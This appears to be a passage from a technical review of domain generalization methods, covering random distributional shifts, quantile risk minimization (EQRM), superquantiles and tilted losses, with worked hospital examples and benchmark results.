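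How well the shifts cancel depends on their covariance matrix, C. The diagonal entry Cᵢᵢ measures how far training domain i has moved from the reference. The off-diagonal entry Cᵢⱼ is positive if domains i and j tend to move in the same direction, so that events unusually common in one are also unusually common in the other. Suppose a learner will make predictions in the reference domain and gives each training domain i a weight βᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove that the learner's expected excess risk in the reference domain is proportional to the sum of βᵢβⱼCᵢⱼ over all i and j.

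For two training domains with C₁₁ = 1, C₂₂ = 4 and C₁₂ = 0, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2. They give a sum of 0.8, compared with 1 for the first domain alone and 1.25 for equal weights. The second domain is worth including even though it has moved much further, but if C₁₂ were 1, its best weight would be zero. When all training domains have moved equally far and are equally correlated, equal weights are best, so ERM on hospitals of equal size is the right method.

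### Why invariance has nothing to find

The bins divide inputs and target jointly, so random weights also change the relation between them. For patients whose inputs fall in some group A, the mean of Y shifts by a random amount with variance

δ²·Var(Y | X in A) / P(X in A).

This is zero only if the inputs determine Y exactly within the group, and it applies to direct causes as much as to other features. In the running example, if a narrow range of X1 contains a tenth of the patients and δ² = 0.001, the mean of Y in that range moves by about 0.14 in a typical new hospital. With enough patients, a test for features whose relation to Y is the same in all hospitals would reject every set, including the true causes. Jeong and Rothenhäusler conclude that there may be no invariant representation under dense shifts.

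Under random shifts, the causal predictor loses its special protection, but protection also matters less. A predictor's risk is its mean loss, so the distributional central limit theorem applies to risk too. In a randomly shifted hospital, risk is approximately normal around its reference value R. For the linear predictors in the running example, errors are Gaussian and the squared error has standard deviation √2·R, so the risk has standard deviation √2·δ·R between hospitals. At δ² = 0.001, the risk is at most about 7% above R in 95% of hospitals. If the reference has s = 1, that limit is 0.72 for b = 2/3 and 2.15 for the causal predictor.

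The predictor with the lowest average risk therefore also has the lowest median and 95th-percentile risk. Eastwood and colleagues, who criticize the average criterion, prove that it is equivalent to the median criterion whenever every predictor's mean and median risk are equal, which is nearly true here.

### Evidence for dense shifts

Jeong and Rothenhäusler first looked for the pattern in GTEx, a collection of gene-expression measurements from 450 donors and 44 tissues. They treated each tissue as a domain, picked 1,000 random pairs of genes, and computed how strongly each pair varies together in each tissue. Under the model, if two tissues' shifts are correlated, plotting the 1,000 values for one tissue against those for the other should show a linear pattern. A linear fit had an R² of 0.708 in one block of the plot and 0.017 in another. The model allows any degree of correlation, so neither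 value could have refuted it. They had a sharper test in checking whether the differences between tissues follow a normal distribution, which they did with brain cortex as the reference.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler's income experiment tests predictions directly. They trained a model of log income on census data from California, then added increasing amounts of data from Puerto Rico, whose economy is very different, and tested the model in each of the other states. When all people had equal weight, the first Puerto Rican data reduced the error for Texas, but further data raised it. For Washington, the error rose from the start. Weighting individuals so that their features matched those of the target state did not prevent either increase. Giving each source a single weight prevented both, and for Washington, Puerto Rico's weight was close to zero.

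To find those weights, Jeong and Rothenhäusler matched the shares of about 500 occupations in the target state. Their method requires unlabeled inputs from the target domain, which a vendor may not have when it trains a model for unknown customers. The experiment supports averaging over well-chosen domains, but also shows that plain pooling can do badly when one unusual source dominates the data. Zhang and Rothenhäusler's method needs only subgroup counts and averages from the target. It adjusts a trained predictor towards these summaries, and adjusts it more when the estimated shift is large. In sales data from ten stores, differences between stores were approximately normal but larger than sampling error would explain, as their model predicts. The adjustment also reduced the prediction error.

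Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, applied a related model to the placement of asylum seekers in the Netherlands. They wanted to predict the share of their first two years that newcomers would spend employed in each of 35 regions. Two-year outcomes are always out of date because they are known only for people who arrived at least two years ago. One-year outcomes are more recent but measure something else. Bansak and colleagues used the older cohort to learn how two-year employment depends on one-year employment and personal background. They then used this relation to estimate two-year employment for the newer cohort and trained the final predictor on those estimates. Its mean squared error was 20–25% lower than that of a predictor trained on either outcome alone. They did not compare it with a causal or minimax predictor, so the result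 supports modeling shifts as random but does not show which criterion is best.

The largest body of evidence comes from replication studies in the social sciences. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analyzed 680 studies at 65 sites. Differences in participants' recorded characteristics did not explain the differences in results between sites. But after suitable standardization, the unexplained shift was usually no larger than the shift in those characteristics, which is consistent with random shifts. Prediction intervals based on this pattern were reliable and much narrower than intervals that assumed the worst possible shift, which were also reliable.

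These sites were all trying to do the same thing. Jin and colleagues warn against applying the model when sites are not, for example when one study recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people. A hospital that changes its rules for ordering antibiotics is a similar case. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (Jin and Rothenhäusler, 2026) therefore combines a systematic shift in some inputs with a random shift in everything. On income data from US states, its estimates were more accurate than those of standard reweighting methods, but its intervals were still too narrow for several states, including California and New York. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that shifts relevant to the outcome may be larger there than shifts in the inputs. If so, a single δ² does not describe both. Rothenhäusler coauthored all these studies, and tests by other groups would strengthen the evidence.

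### Failure in a minority of domains

Eastwood and colleagues object that a predictor with a good average can do quite poorly on large subsets of domains. In the running example, average risk does not distinguish between the rows of the table. In each row, s has mean 4, so the vendor chooses b = 1/3 and the average risk is 1.33.

| Distribution of s | Risk in most hospitals | Risk in the noisy hospitals |
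|---|---|---|
| 4 everywhere | 1.33 | none are noisier |
| 1 in 90%, 31 in 10% | 1.00 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 99%, 301 in 1% | 1.00 | 34.33 |

The predictor with the lowest average risk is worse than the causal predictor only in hospitals where s exceeds 2·E[s] + 2. Because s cannot be negative, these are fewer than half of all hospitals. They can still be a large minority, but then they are only slightly worse off. For example, if s is 0 in 60% of hospitals and 20 in the rest, the vendor chooses b = 0.2, and the noisy hospitals have a risk of 2.08 instead of 2. Severe failures have to be rare, because common ones would raise the average and lead the vendor to choose a smaller b.

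That is little comfort to patients in the rare hospital with a risk of 34. Defenders of expected utility can reply that such a failure is more than 34 times as harmful as a risk of 1, and that the vendor should average harm instead of risk. If harm grows with the square of a hospital's risk, the best b for the distribution in the table's second row falls from 0.33 to about 0.22. The risk in noisy hospitals drops from 4.33 to 2.72, and the risk elsewhere rises from 1.00 to 1.27. This answers the objection in principle, but the vendor must decide how fast harm grows with risk, and plain ERM no longer minimizes the right quantity.

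The objection is weak where shifts are dense and small, because no sizable group of hospitals is far from the average. It is strongest where a few hospitals differ sharply from the rest, but there the average is also hard to learn. If one hospital in ten has s = 31, a vendor with ten training hospitals has a 35% chance of seeing none of these noisy hospitals. The vendor would then choose b = 2/3, which gives a risk of 14 in noisy hospitals and a true average risk of 2.00, no better than the causal predictor's.

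## The case for minimizing a quantile of risk

A hospital that buys a predictor wants to know how well it will work there. A low average risk over all hospitals doesn't tell it much, and a worst-case guarantee gives up accuracy to cover hospitals that may never exist. Eastwood and colleagues propose a guarantee that covers most domains. The vendor picks a probability α, such as 0.9, and the learner looks for the lowest risk level t that the vendor can promise with that probability:

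minimize t over f and t, subject to P( Rₑ(f) ≤ t ) ≥ α, with e drawn from Q.

For a fixed predictor, the smallest t that satisfies the constraint is the α-quantile of its risk distribution. The learner therefore looks for the predictor with the lowest α-quantile of risk. Eastwood and colleagues call the goal *probable domain generalization* and the optimization problem *quantile risk minimization*.

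Their paper argues for the proposal partly by stating that predictors with a low average risk provably lack robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a thesis by one of the coauthors, says only that they can lack robustness. The weaker claim is better because, under small dense shifts, the predictor with the lowest average risk also has the lowest 95th-percentile risk.

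### What the guarantee offers

A customer can understand what the level α means. With α = 0.9 and t = 1.3, a hospital drawn at random has at least a 90% chance of a risk at or below 1.3. Many other domain generalization methods have a setting, such as a penalty weight, whose size means little outside the training code.

The vendor also doesn't have to decide how fast harm grows with risk, which it would need to do to minimize average harm. Suppose harm is the square of a hospital's risk. The 0.9-quantile of harm is then the square of the 0.9-quantile of risk, so the same predictor minimizes both. This holds for any continuous, increasing relation between risk and harm, because a quantile depends on how the domains rank. For the same reason, the quantile doesn't depend on how high the risk gets beyond the chosen level.

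Finally, minimizing a quantile of risk doesn't require a description of the possible domains. Hospitals differ in many ways, but each contributes a single number to a predictor's risk distribution. Causal methods assume that certain mechanisms never change, which Eastwood and colleagues consider hard to justify and impossible to test when the causes of the shift are unknown. Their own method assumes that domains are drawn independently from Q, which is seldom true in practice.

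### Chance constraints and value at risk

Control engineers have long made this compromise. An autopilot that must withstand every conceivable gust may be impossible to build, or may fly badly in ordinary weather. A *chance constraint* requires only that the aircraft stay within its limits with a probability of, say, 99.9%. Eastwood and colleagues cite this tradition along with smoothed analysis, a branch of computer science that explains why some algorithms are usually fast even though a few contrived inputs make them very slow.

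In finance, the α-quantile of a distribution of losses is called the *value at risk*. If a bank's one-day value at risk at level 0.99 is $10 million, the bank should lose more than that on about one day in a hundred. Quantile risk is the same measure applied to a predictor's risks across domains instead of a bank's losses across days.

Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 moves the criterion from worst-case risk to median risk. At α = 1, the bound on risk must hold in every domain except a set of probability zero, which is equivalent to worst-case risk if Q gives some probability to every possible domain. (If the domains form a continuum, risk must vary continuously along it, and Q must give some probability to every small region.) At α = 0.5, the learner minimizes the median risk, which can produce a different predictor than minimizing the average when the risk distribution is skewed.

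### The running example with a known distribution

In the running example, the risk of any weight b other than 0 rises with s. The α-quantile of the risk is therefore the risk at the α-quantile of s, written s_α, and the best weight is

b = 2/(2 + s_α).

This is the minimax weight for the bound S = s_α. The vendor who applied the minimax rule had to choose S by judgment, but here α and the distribution of s determine it.

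Suppose that log s has a standard normal distribution. Then s has a median of 1, a mean of 1.65, a 90th percentile of 3.6 and a 99th percentile of 10.2. Eastwood and colleagues used the same distribution in their test of the model, if the 0.5 in their log-normal distribution is a standard deviation.

| Criterion | b | Risk at s = 1 | Risk at the 99th-percentile s | Share of domains worse than causal predictor |
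|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (α = 0.5) | 0.667 | 0.67 | 4.77 | 8.3% |
| Mean | 0.548 | 0.71 | 3.49 | 4.8% |
| α = 0.9 | 0.357 | 0.95 | 2.13 | 1.3% |
| α = 0.99 | 0.163 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 0.09% |
| Worst case | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | none |

Minimizing the mean is more cautious than minimizing the median because a few large values of s raise the mean. With this distribution, minimizing average risk is the same as minimizing the 69th percentile. A vendor who switches from minimizing the mean to minimizing the 90th percentile (α = 0.9) lowers the 90th-percentile risk from 1.49 to 1.29 but raises the average risk from 0.90 to 1.04.

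In the table, even the very cautious choice α = 0.99 beats the causal predictor in more than 999 domains out of 1,000. A vendor who believes this distribution of s could prefer the causal predictor only if the remaining domains mattered enormously. But the result depends on the far tail of the log-normal distribution, where a vendor with a few training hospitals has no data.

Eastwood and colleagues trained predictors on data from 1,000 domains with 200,000 samples each. At each quantile level α of the test risk, the predictor trained for that α had the lowest risk. As α approached 1, the coefficients approached those of the causal predictor, and the risk distribution became concentrated at the causal predictor's risk. The estimated quantiles were less accurate with fewer domains.

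### The algorithm

In practice the learner knows only its risks in the training domains. *Empirical quantile risk minimization* (EQRM) repeats four steps until training converges:

1. Compute the predictor's average loss in each of the m training domains, which gives m numbers L₁, …, L_m.
2. Fit a smooth distribution to these numbers by *kernel density estimation*. This method places a small bell curve, or kernel, on each number and averages the curves. The width of the curves is the *bandwidth* h. By default, h = (4/(3m))^0.2 · σ̂, where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the m risks.
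3. Find the α-quantile q of the fitted distribution by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.
4. Change the predictor's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers q most quickly.

Differentiating the equation that defines q shows what the fourth step does. Each training domain receives a weight that is highest when its risk is close to q, and the update lowers the weighted average of the risks. Because h depends on σ̂, the update also changes the spread of the risks. When α is high, q lies above most of the risks, so a smaller spread lowers q.

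This is easier to see with a simpler estimate that fits one Gaussian to all m risks. The objective then becomes

μ̂ + Φ⁻¹(α)·σ̂,

where μ̂ is the mean of the training risks and Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. The multiplier Φ⁻¹(α) is 0 at α = 0.5, 1.28 at α = 0.9 and 2.33 at α = 0.99. At α = 0.5 the learner minimizes the plain average over training domains, and above that it also pays for differences between them. The earlier method V-REx works similarly but penalizes the variance instead of the standard deviation.

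### Estimating risks above the training maximum

Without smoothing, the α-quantile of the risks from three training hospitals is the largest of the three for every α above 2/3. Changing α within that range would have no effect, and quantile risk minimization would coincide with group DRO. The unsmoothed estimate also gives zero probability to any risk above the training maximum, which amounts to assuming that no future hospital will be harder than the hardest one so far.

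The bell curves remove that assumption, because the curve centered on the largest training risk extends beyond it and so gives some probability to higher risks. As α approaches 1, the estimated quantile rises without limit unless the spread of the training risks is zero.

With three training hospitals at s = 1, 2 and 4, Group DRO optimizes for s = 4, which gives b = 0.33. EQRM with the default kernels behaves as if it were optimizing for s = 4.75 at α = 0.9, which gives b = 0.30, and for s = 6.45 at α = 0.99, which gives b = 0.24. With the Gaussian estimate, the corresponding values of s are 4.29 and 5.89. The four EQRM results use the same data and differ because of α and the assumed shape of the tail.

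Under the Gaussian estimate at α = 0.9, the three hospitals' risks get weights of −0.23, 0.19 and 1.03. The negative weight means that the learner accepts a higher risk in the easiest hospital to make the three risks more equal. Group DRO uses only non-negative weights, so it can't do this. Extending the pattern of the training risks in this way is called *risk extrapolation*.

Eastwood and colleagues point out that each rule for choosing the bandwidth encodes an assumption about how heavy the right tail is. Of the three rules they tried, Bernard Silverman's common rule of thumb worked very well, the default worked well, and a rule based on the median distance between risks worked poorly. The results on causal predictors require that the bandwidth shrink to zero only if the spread of all the training risks does, and only the default satisfies this condition. Silverman's rule can violate it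 because it also uses the range of the middle half of the risks. If the risks in the middle half were equal, the bandwidth would be zero even if one training hospital had a disastrously high risk.

### A bound on the share of domains

EQRM minimizes an estimated quantile, and the estimate could be too optimistic for the predictor it selects. Eastwood and colleagues prove that this problem disappears with enough data. Given m training domains with n samples each, the following holds with high probability for all allowed predictors at once:

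| true (α − ε₂)-quantile of risk − estimated α-quantile of risk | ≤ ε₁.

The error ε₁ in the promised risk level goes to zero as the number of patients per hospital (samples per domain) grows, and the error ε₂ in the promised share of hospitals goes to zero as the number of hospitals (domains) grows. For example, if the estimated 0.95-quantile is 1.30, with ε₁ = 0.05 and ε₂ = 0.03, the vendor can promise a risk of at most 1.35 in at least 92% of hospitals.

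The quantile bound concerns the share of new domains in which the predictor does well, whereas Blanchard and colleagues' bound for average risk concerns the expected loss in a new domain. Neither restricts the kind of shift, and both require independent draws from Q. The proof for quantiles is harder because a quantile is not an expectation of the loss. Smoothing helps by limiting how irregular the estimated risk distributions can be, though it adds some bias. The quantile bound is tight only with many domains, which Eastwood and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

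### Recovering the causal predictor

As α approaches 1, EQRM equalizes the risks in the training domains. The proof is short for the Gaussian estimate. Write c for Φ⁻¹(α), and suppose that some allowed predictor f₀ has the same risk in every training domain, so that its σ̂ is zero. EQRM chooses a predictor f whose objective is no higher than that of f₀:

μ̂(f) + c·σ̂(f) ≤ μ̂(f₀).

Squared error is never negative, so σ̂(f) is at most μ̂(f₀)/c. As α approaches 1, c grows without limit, so the spread of the risks shrinks to zero. The mean risk of f is also no higher than that of any equal-risk predictor f₀. In the limit, EQRM therefore finds a *minimal invariant-risk predictor*, which has the lowest risk among all predictors whose risk is the same in every domain. The same result holds for kernels with the default bandwidth.

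This predictor is the causal one under five assumptions:

- The target Y is a linear function of observed features plus noise.
- The learner considers only linear predictors.
- The loss is squared error.
- The causal predictor has the same risk in every domain.
- The training domains differ enough that no other linear predictor has equal risk in all of them and a risk no higher than the causal predictor's.

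In the running example, two hospitals with different values of s satisfy the last assumption. A linear predictor has risk (β1 + β2 − 1)² + 2(1 − β2)² + β2²·s, which is equal in both hospitals only if β2 = 0. The risk is then at most 2 only if β1 = 1. More generally, Eastwood and colleagues show that interventions are needed only on features that are effects of Y, while the other features need only enough ordinary variation. Comparable earlier theorems required at least one intervention on every feature.

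The assumption of equal risk for the causal predictor matters most. It fails whenever Y is harder to predict from its causes in some domains than in others. Hospitals may well violate it, since Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins on the ward, and hospitals see different proportions of such cases. The risk formula shows what EQRM would then look for in the running example:

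| Noise variances that differ between domains | Minimal invariant-risk predictor |
|---|---|
| N2 only, or N1 and N2 | X1 (causal) |
| N_Y only, or N1 and N_Y | X2 |
| N1 only | (1 − b)·X1 + b·X2 with b = 2/(2 + s) |
| N_Y and N2, or all three | none |

If only N_Y varies, the predictor with equal risk everywhere uses the effect X2 and ignores the cause. In the hospital example, it would predict the severity of an illness from antibiotic orders alone. This can be reasonable, because the predictor's risk is s in every hospital, while the causal predictor's risk rises without limit as N_Y becomes noisier. Eastwood and colleagues conclude that invariant risk suits someone who wants stable performance. Someone who wants to find the causes of Y should use a method that looks for an invariant relation between features and target, such as *invariant risk minimization* (IRM). Despite its name, IRM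 allows the risk to differ between domains and seeks features from which the same predictor is best in every domain.

The row for N1 corrects an error in the paper's appendix. Every predictor on the line (1 − b)·X1 + b·X2 has invariant risk in this case, and the one with the lowest risk lies between the causal predictor and X2 alone. Eastwood and colleagues instead state that the solution is the causal predictor if N_Y has a smaller variance than N2, and X2 alone if it has a larger one. The error does not affect the theorem, because the theorem's last assumption rules this case out.

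Letting α approach 1 in the algorithm is also different from setting α = 1 in the definition. Suppose that s never exceeds 4 in any hospital. The worst-case predictor then has b = 1/3, but EQRM trained on hospitals with s = 1, 2 and 4 approaches b = 0 as α approaches 1, because its Gaussian estimate has no upper bound. It approaches 0 so slowly that reaching b = 0.1 would require an α within 10⁻²⁴ of 1.

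### Colored digits

One of the experiments that Eastwood and colleagues published in 2022 uses *ColoredMNIST*, the dataset of colored digits on which group DRO did little better than ERM. The dataset is a standard test of whether a learner can ignore a misleading feature. Its designers deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the images, so a learner that classifies perfectly by shape is right 75% of the time in every domain. Color predicts the label more accurately than that in both training domains, so a learner that minimizes training loss relies on color, which is usually wrong in the test domain.

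The table shows test-domain accuracy, averaged over ten runs. For the last column, training used ERM for the first 400 steps and then switched to the method itself.

| Method | Random start | After ERM pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Group DRO | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| IRM | 52.5% | 69.7% |
| V-REx | 55.2% | 71.6% |
| EQRM | 53.4% | 71.4% |

With pretraining, EQRM came close to the 72.1% accuracy of the network trained on gray digits. V-REx did equally well, and pretraining affected accuracy far more than the choice between the two methods. Group DRO failed because a predictor that relies on color has the lowest risk in the harder of the two training domains.

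This is evidence for the result on invariant risk, but not for the promise about a share α of domains. The values of α ranged from 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, equivalent to multiplying the standard deviation by about 14 to 45. Nobody can estimate such probabilities from two training domains, and α served only as a penalty weight here. The test domain also reverses the relation between color and label, so it is not a plausible draw from the same distribution as the training domains. Eastwood and colleagues used data from the test domain to choose every method's settings. They call this less than ideal but difficult to avoid with this dataset, and a vendor without data from its future customers could not do it.

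### Camera traps

Testing the quantile promise requires many test domains. The *iWildCam* dataset contains pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, and each camera is a domain. Eastwood and colleagues trained models to recognize 182 animal species in pictures from 243 cameras, then tested them on 48 other cameras.

| Training method | Mean risk | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Highest |
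|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| EQRM, α = 0.25 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.48 | 5.03 | 5.26 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

With α = 0.9, EQRM's 90th-percentile risk was a third lower than ERM's. Group DRO (mean 1.73, maximum 5.54) and IRM (mean 1.53, maximum 7.46) both had higher mean and maximum risks than ERM.

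If α worked as intended, each setting would have the lowest risk at its own quantile. This was true for α = 0.9 and α = 0.99, but not for the lower settings. The predictor trained for the median had a higher median risk than the one trained for α = 0.9, and the setting α = 0.25 did badly even at the 25th percentile. One reason may be that each training step used 32 images from 8 cameras, so the algorithm estimated the risk distribution from eight averages of about four images each. Much of the variation between those averages must have come from chance differences between images rather than differences between cameras.

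More surprisingly, the cautious settings also had a lower mean risk than ERM, although the theory predicts a trade-off because ERM minimizes average risk. Eastwood and colleagues offer two explanations. The 48 test cameras are a small sample and may differ from the training cameras by chance. They may also come from a different distribution, because the test domains in WILDS, the collection that includes iWildCam, tend to be harder than the training domains. Harder test cameras would give a predictor trained for difficult domains an advantage on average too. A third possibility is that some of the gain came from extra training, since every EQRM run started from a finished ERM model and trained it further.

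EQRM's advantage over ERM looks smaller in accuracy than in risk. On new cameras, ERM's accuracy was 71.5% and EQRM's ranged from 71.3% to 73.5%, excluding the failed setting α = 0.25. Eastwood and colleagues also report that accuracy dropped between familiar and new cameras by 5.5 points under ERM and by an average of 2.38 points under EQRM. That average includes α = 0.25, where accuracy rose from 54.3% to 58.3%; without it, the average drop is 4.0 points.

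### Molecules

*OGB-MolPCBA* has far more domains, with 44,930 for training and 43,793 for testing. The task is to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests, and each domain is a group of molecules with the same core structure. Domains contain an average of only 3.6 molecules.

These results show a small trade-off between mean risk and tail risk. ERM had the lowest mean risk, at 0.051, compared with 0.052 to 0.054 for EQRM. With α = 0.99, EQRM lowered the 90th-percentile risk from 0.13 to 0.11 and the 99th-percentile risk from 0.49 to 0.46. The highest risk in any test domain fell from 16.04 to 7.16.

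The last of these numbers, the highest risk, is weak evidence, although Eastwood and colleagues emphasize it. It comes from one domain out of 43,793, and if that domain has only three or four molecules, it may reflect a single very wrong prediction. The gains at the 90th and 99th percentiles are more reliable because they involve many domains, but they are small. On average precision, the usual measure for this dataset, ERM scored 27.3 and EQRM scored between 27.1 and 27.4.

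The paper's table for this dataset also lists IRM, group DRO and CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across domains, but these rows contain errors. The quantiles for IRM and group DRO are identical to those for iWildCam. CORAL has a median risk of 0.32 and a mean of 0.055, which is impossible if no risk is negative. Robey reprints the table unchanged. The results for this dataset can therefore be used to compare EQRM with ERM, but not with other robust methods.

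### Image benchmarks with few domains

Most research on domain generalization uses smaller collections, such as the image datasets in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed benchmark. Eastwood and colleagues report results on five of these datasets, each with four to six domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Researchers hold out one domain at a time and average the results, because there are too few domains to compare quantiles meaningfully.

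When Eastwood and colleagues chose settings on held-out data from the training domains, EQRM averaged 64.1% accuracy and ERM 63.3%. CORAL was the best, at 64.6%, while V-REx reached 61.9%, IRM 61.6% and group DRO 60.9%. When they chose settings on data from the test domain, EQRM averaged 65.1% and ERM 65.0%, so EQRM's lead shrank from 0.8 points to 0.1.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ERM does about as well as methods designed for domain generalization. Eastwood and colleagues reply that average performance hides the progress those methods have made in the tail. They recommend that benchmarks include many test domains and report the whole distribution of risk. This is sensible under any criterion, because a risk distribution can reveal failures in any trained predictor. The claim about hidden progress has less support, because IRM and group DRO both had a higher 99th-percentile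 risk than ERM on iWildCam.

### Choosing the level after training

EQRM requires the vendor to fix α before training, although hospitals may want different levels of caution. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (2024) describes a network that takes the level as an additional input, so each user can set it at deployment. One experiment used simulated domains in which Y was close to X in half the cases and close to −X in the other half. The experimenters measured how far each predictor fell short of the best predictor for each level. The largest shortfall at any level was 0.87 for the adjustable network, 2.01 for a predictor trained for the worst case and 6.18 for one trained for the average.

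The experiment shows the value of leaving the level open, but its levels refer to superquantiles, so it does not test quantile risk. The paper prefers the superquantile because users can interpret its level and because it is a *coherent* risk measure. Coherent measures satisfy several conditions that quantiles can violate. For instance, a coherent measure of the sum of two losses never exceeds the sum of its values for each loss.

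## Tilted losses, superquantiles and variance penalties

A quantile of risk does not depend on how large the risks above it are. Suppose s is 1 in 92% of hospitals and 31 in the other 8%. The 0.9-quantile of s is then 1, so a vendor who minimizes the 0.9-quantile of risk chooses b = 2/3, the same as if every hospital had s = 1. The risk in the noisy hospitals is then 14, compared with 2 for the causal predictor. If the noisy hospitals had s = 301 instead, their risk would be 134, and the vendor would still choose b = 2/3. In this example, the quantile rule is even less cautious than minimizing average risk, which gives b = 0.37.

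Superquantiles, tilted losses and variance penalties all depend on how large the worst risks are. Each starts from the average risk and has a parameter that gives high-risk domains more weight.

### The mean of the worst domains

The superquantile at level α is the mean risk over the worst 1 − α share of domains. In the example, the worst tenth consists of the noisy hospitals and a few ordinary ones, where s averages 25. Minimizing the 0.9-superquantile therefore gives b = 2/(2 + 25) = 0.07. The risk is then 1.72 in ordinary hospitals and 1.88 in noisy ones.

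The same method works for any distribution of s, because risk rises linearly with s. The vendor takes the formula for the best quantile predictor, b = 2/(2 + s_α), and replaces s_α with the mean of s beyond that quantile. If log s has a standard normal distribution, the 0.9-quantile of s is 3.6 and the mean beyond it is about 6.4, so b falls from 0.36 to 0.24. The mean risk in the worst tenth of hospitals falls from 1.64 to 1.52, while the average over all hospitals rises from 1.04 to 1.26. The average rises by more than the mean in the worst tenth falls, so the change is reasonable only if high risks do disproportionate harm.

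A learner does not have to find the worst domains before averaging over them. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, give a standard formula from finance, which in the notation used here is

superquantile = min over γ of { γ + E[max(R − γ, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

The best γ is the α-quantile. The learner can adjust γ and the predictor together. If the loss is convex in the predictor's parameters, the whole objective is convex too, whereas the quantile of a convex loss may not be.

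### Coherence

In 1999 the mathematician Philippe Artzner and three coauthors listed conditions that a sensible measure of financial risk should satisfy, and called measures that satisfy them *coherent*. For risk across domains, the conditions are:

- If one predictor's risk is at most another's in every domain, its score is no higher.
- Adding a constant to the risk in every domain adds the same constant to the score.
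- Multiplying every risk by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- The score of a sum of two risks is at most the sum of their scores.

Superquantiles satisfy all four, but quantiles violate the last one. Suppose predictor A has a risk of 10 in 6% of hospitals and 1 elsewhere, and predictor B has the same risks but fails in a different 6%. Each has a 0.9-quantile of 1. If the vendor assigns each patient to A or B at random, the risk is 5.5 in 12% of hospitals, and the 0.9-quantile rises to 5.5. The quantile gets worse even though mixing only spreads the failures across more hospitals and makes each one less severe. The 0.9-superquantile falls from 6.4 for either predictor alone to 5.5 for the mixture.

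When the number of domains is finite, the coherent measures are exactly those that equal the highest expected risk over some set of probability distributions. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule for choosing under unknown probabilities has the same form. For the superquantile, Eastwood and colleagues prove that the set contains every reweighting that multiplies no domain's probability by more than 1/(1 − α). The superquantile therefore also protects against errors in the distribution over domains, up to this factor. At α = 0.9, rare hospitals could be up to ten times as common as the vendor assumes.

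With few training domains, this protection soon reaches its limit. With α = 0.5 and three training hospitals at s = 1, 2 and 4, no hospital's weight may exceed 2/3. The worst reweighting puts 2/3 on s = 4 and 1/3 on s = 2, which gives b = 0.375. When α is at least 2/3, all the weight can go to s = 4, and the method coincides with group DRO. Unlike EQRM, it cannot account for a hospital worse than the worst one in training.

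### Tilted losses

Instead of separating domains into a worst share and the rest, a learner can increase the weight smoothly with the loss. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed this for machine learning, using a device long familiar in statistics and probability theory. For losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N, the tilted loss is

(1/t)·log( (1/N)·Σ exp(t·ℓᵢ) ).

Near t = 0, the tilted loss is approximately the mean loss plus t/2 times the variance of the losses, so it tends to the mean as t goes to 0. For positive t, the sum of exponentials lies between exp(tL) and N·exp(tL), where L is the largest of the N losses. The tilted loss therefore lies between L − log(N)/t and L, and tends to L as t goes to infinity. By the same argument, it tends to the smallest loss as t goes to minus infinity. A positive t gives large losses more weight, and a negative t gives them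 less, which helps when they come from mislabeled data. For models such as linear and logistic regression, Li and colleagues prove that raising a positive t never increases the maximum loss of the solution and never decreases its average loss.

The tilted loss is also a worst case, with a price on unlikely reweightings. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ·log(qᵢ/pᵢ) measures how far weights q are from weights p, and is zero only when they are equal. Let u be equal weights and let w be weights proportional to exp(t·ℓᵢ), with t positive. Substituting the definition of w gives, for any q,

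Σ qᵢℓᵢ − (1/t)·KL(q‖u) = tilted loss − (1/t)·KL(q‖w).

The right-hand side is highest when q = w, where it equals the tilted loss. The tilted loss is therefore the highest average loss, minus a penalty, that an adversary could reach by choosing the weights q, where the penalty is 1/t per unit of divergence from equal weights. Group DRO has no penalty, and the superquantile has none but caps each weight. Each training step uses the average of the gradients weighted by w, so the largest losses count most.

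Minimizing the tilted risk is the same as minimizing average harm if harm is proportional to exp(t × risk). Each additional unit of risk then multiplies the harm by about 2.7 at t = 1 and by about 148 at t = 5. A vendor who wants to minimize average harm instead of average risk could choose t to match how fast harm grows with risk, provided that the growth is roughly exponential.

### From samples to groups

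A learner that tilts individual losses protects against badly predicted patients, who may be spread over all hospitals. To protect against bad hospitals, it must first average the losses within each one and then tilt the averages:

(1/t)·log( Σ (n_g/N)·exp(t·R_g) ),

where R_g is the average loss in group g and n_g is the group's size. To treat hospitals as equally likely draws from one distribution, the vendor would replace n_g/N by equal weights. With training hospitals at s = 1, 2 and 4, equal weights give b = 0.43 at t = 1 and 0.37 at t = 5, between ERM's 0.46 and group DRO's 0.33.

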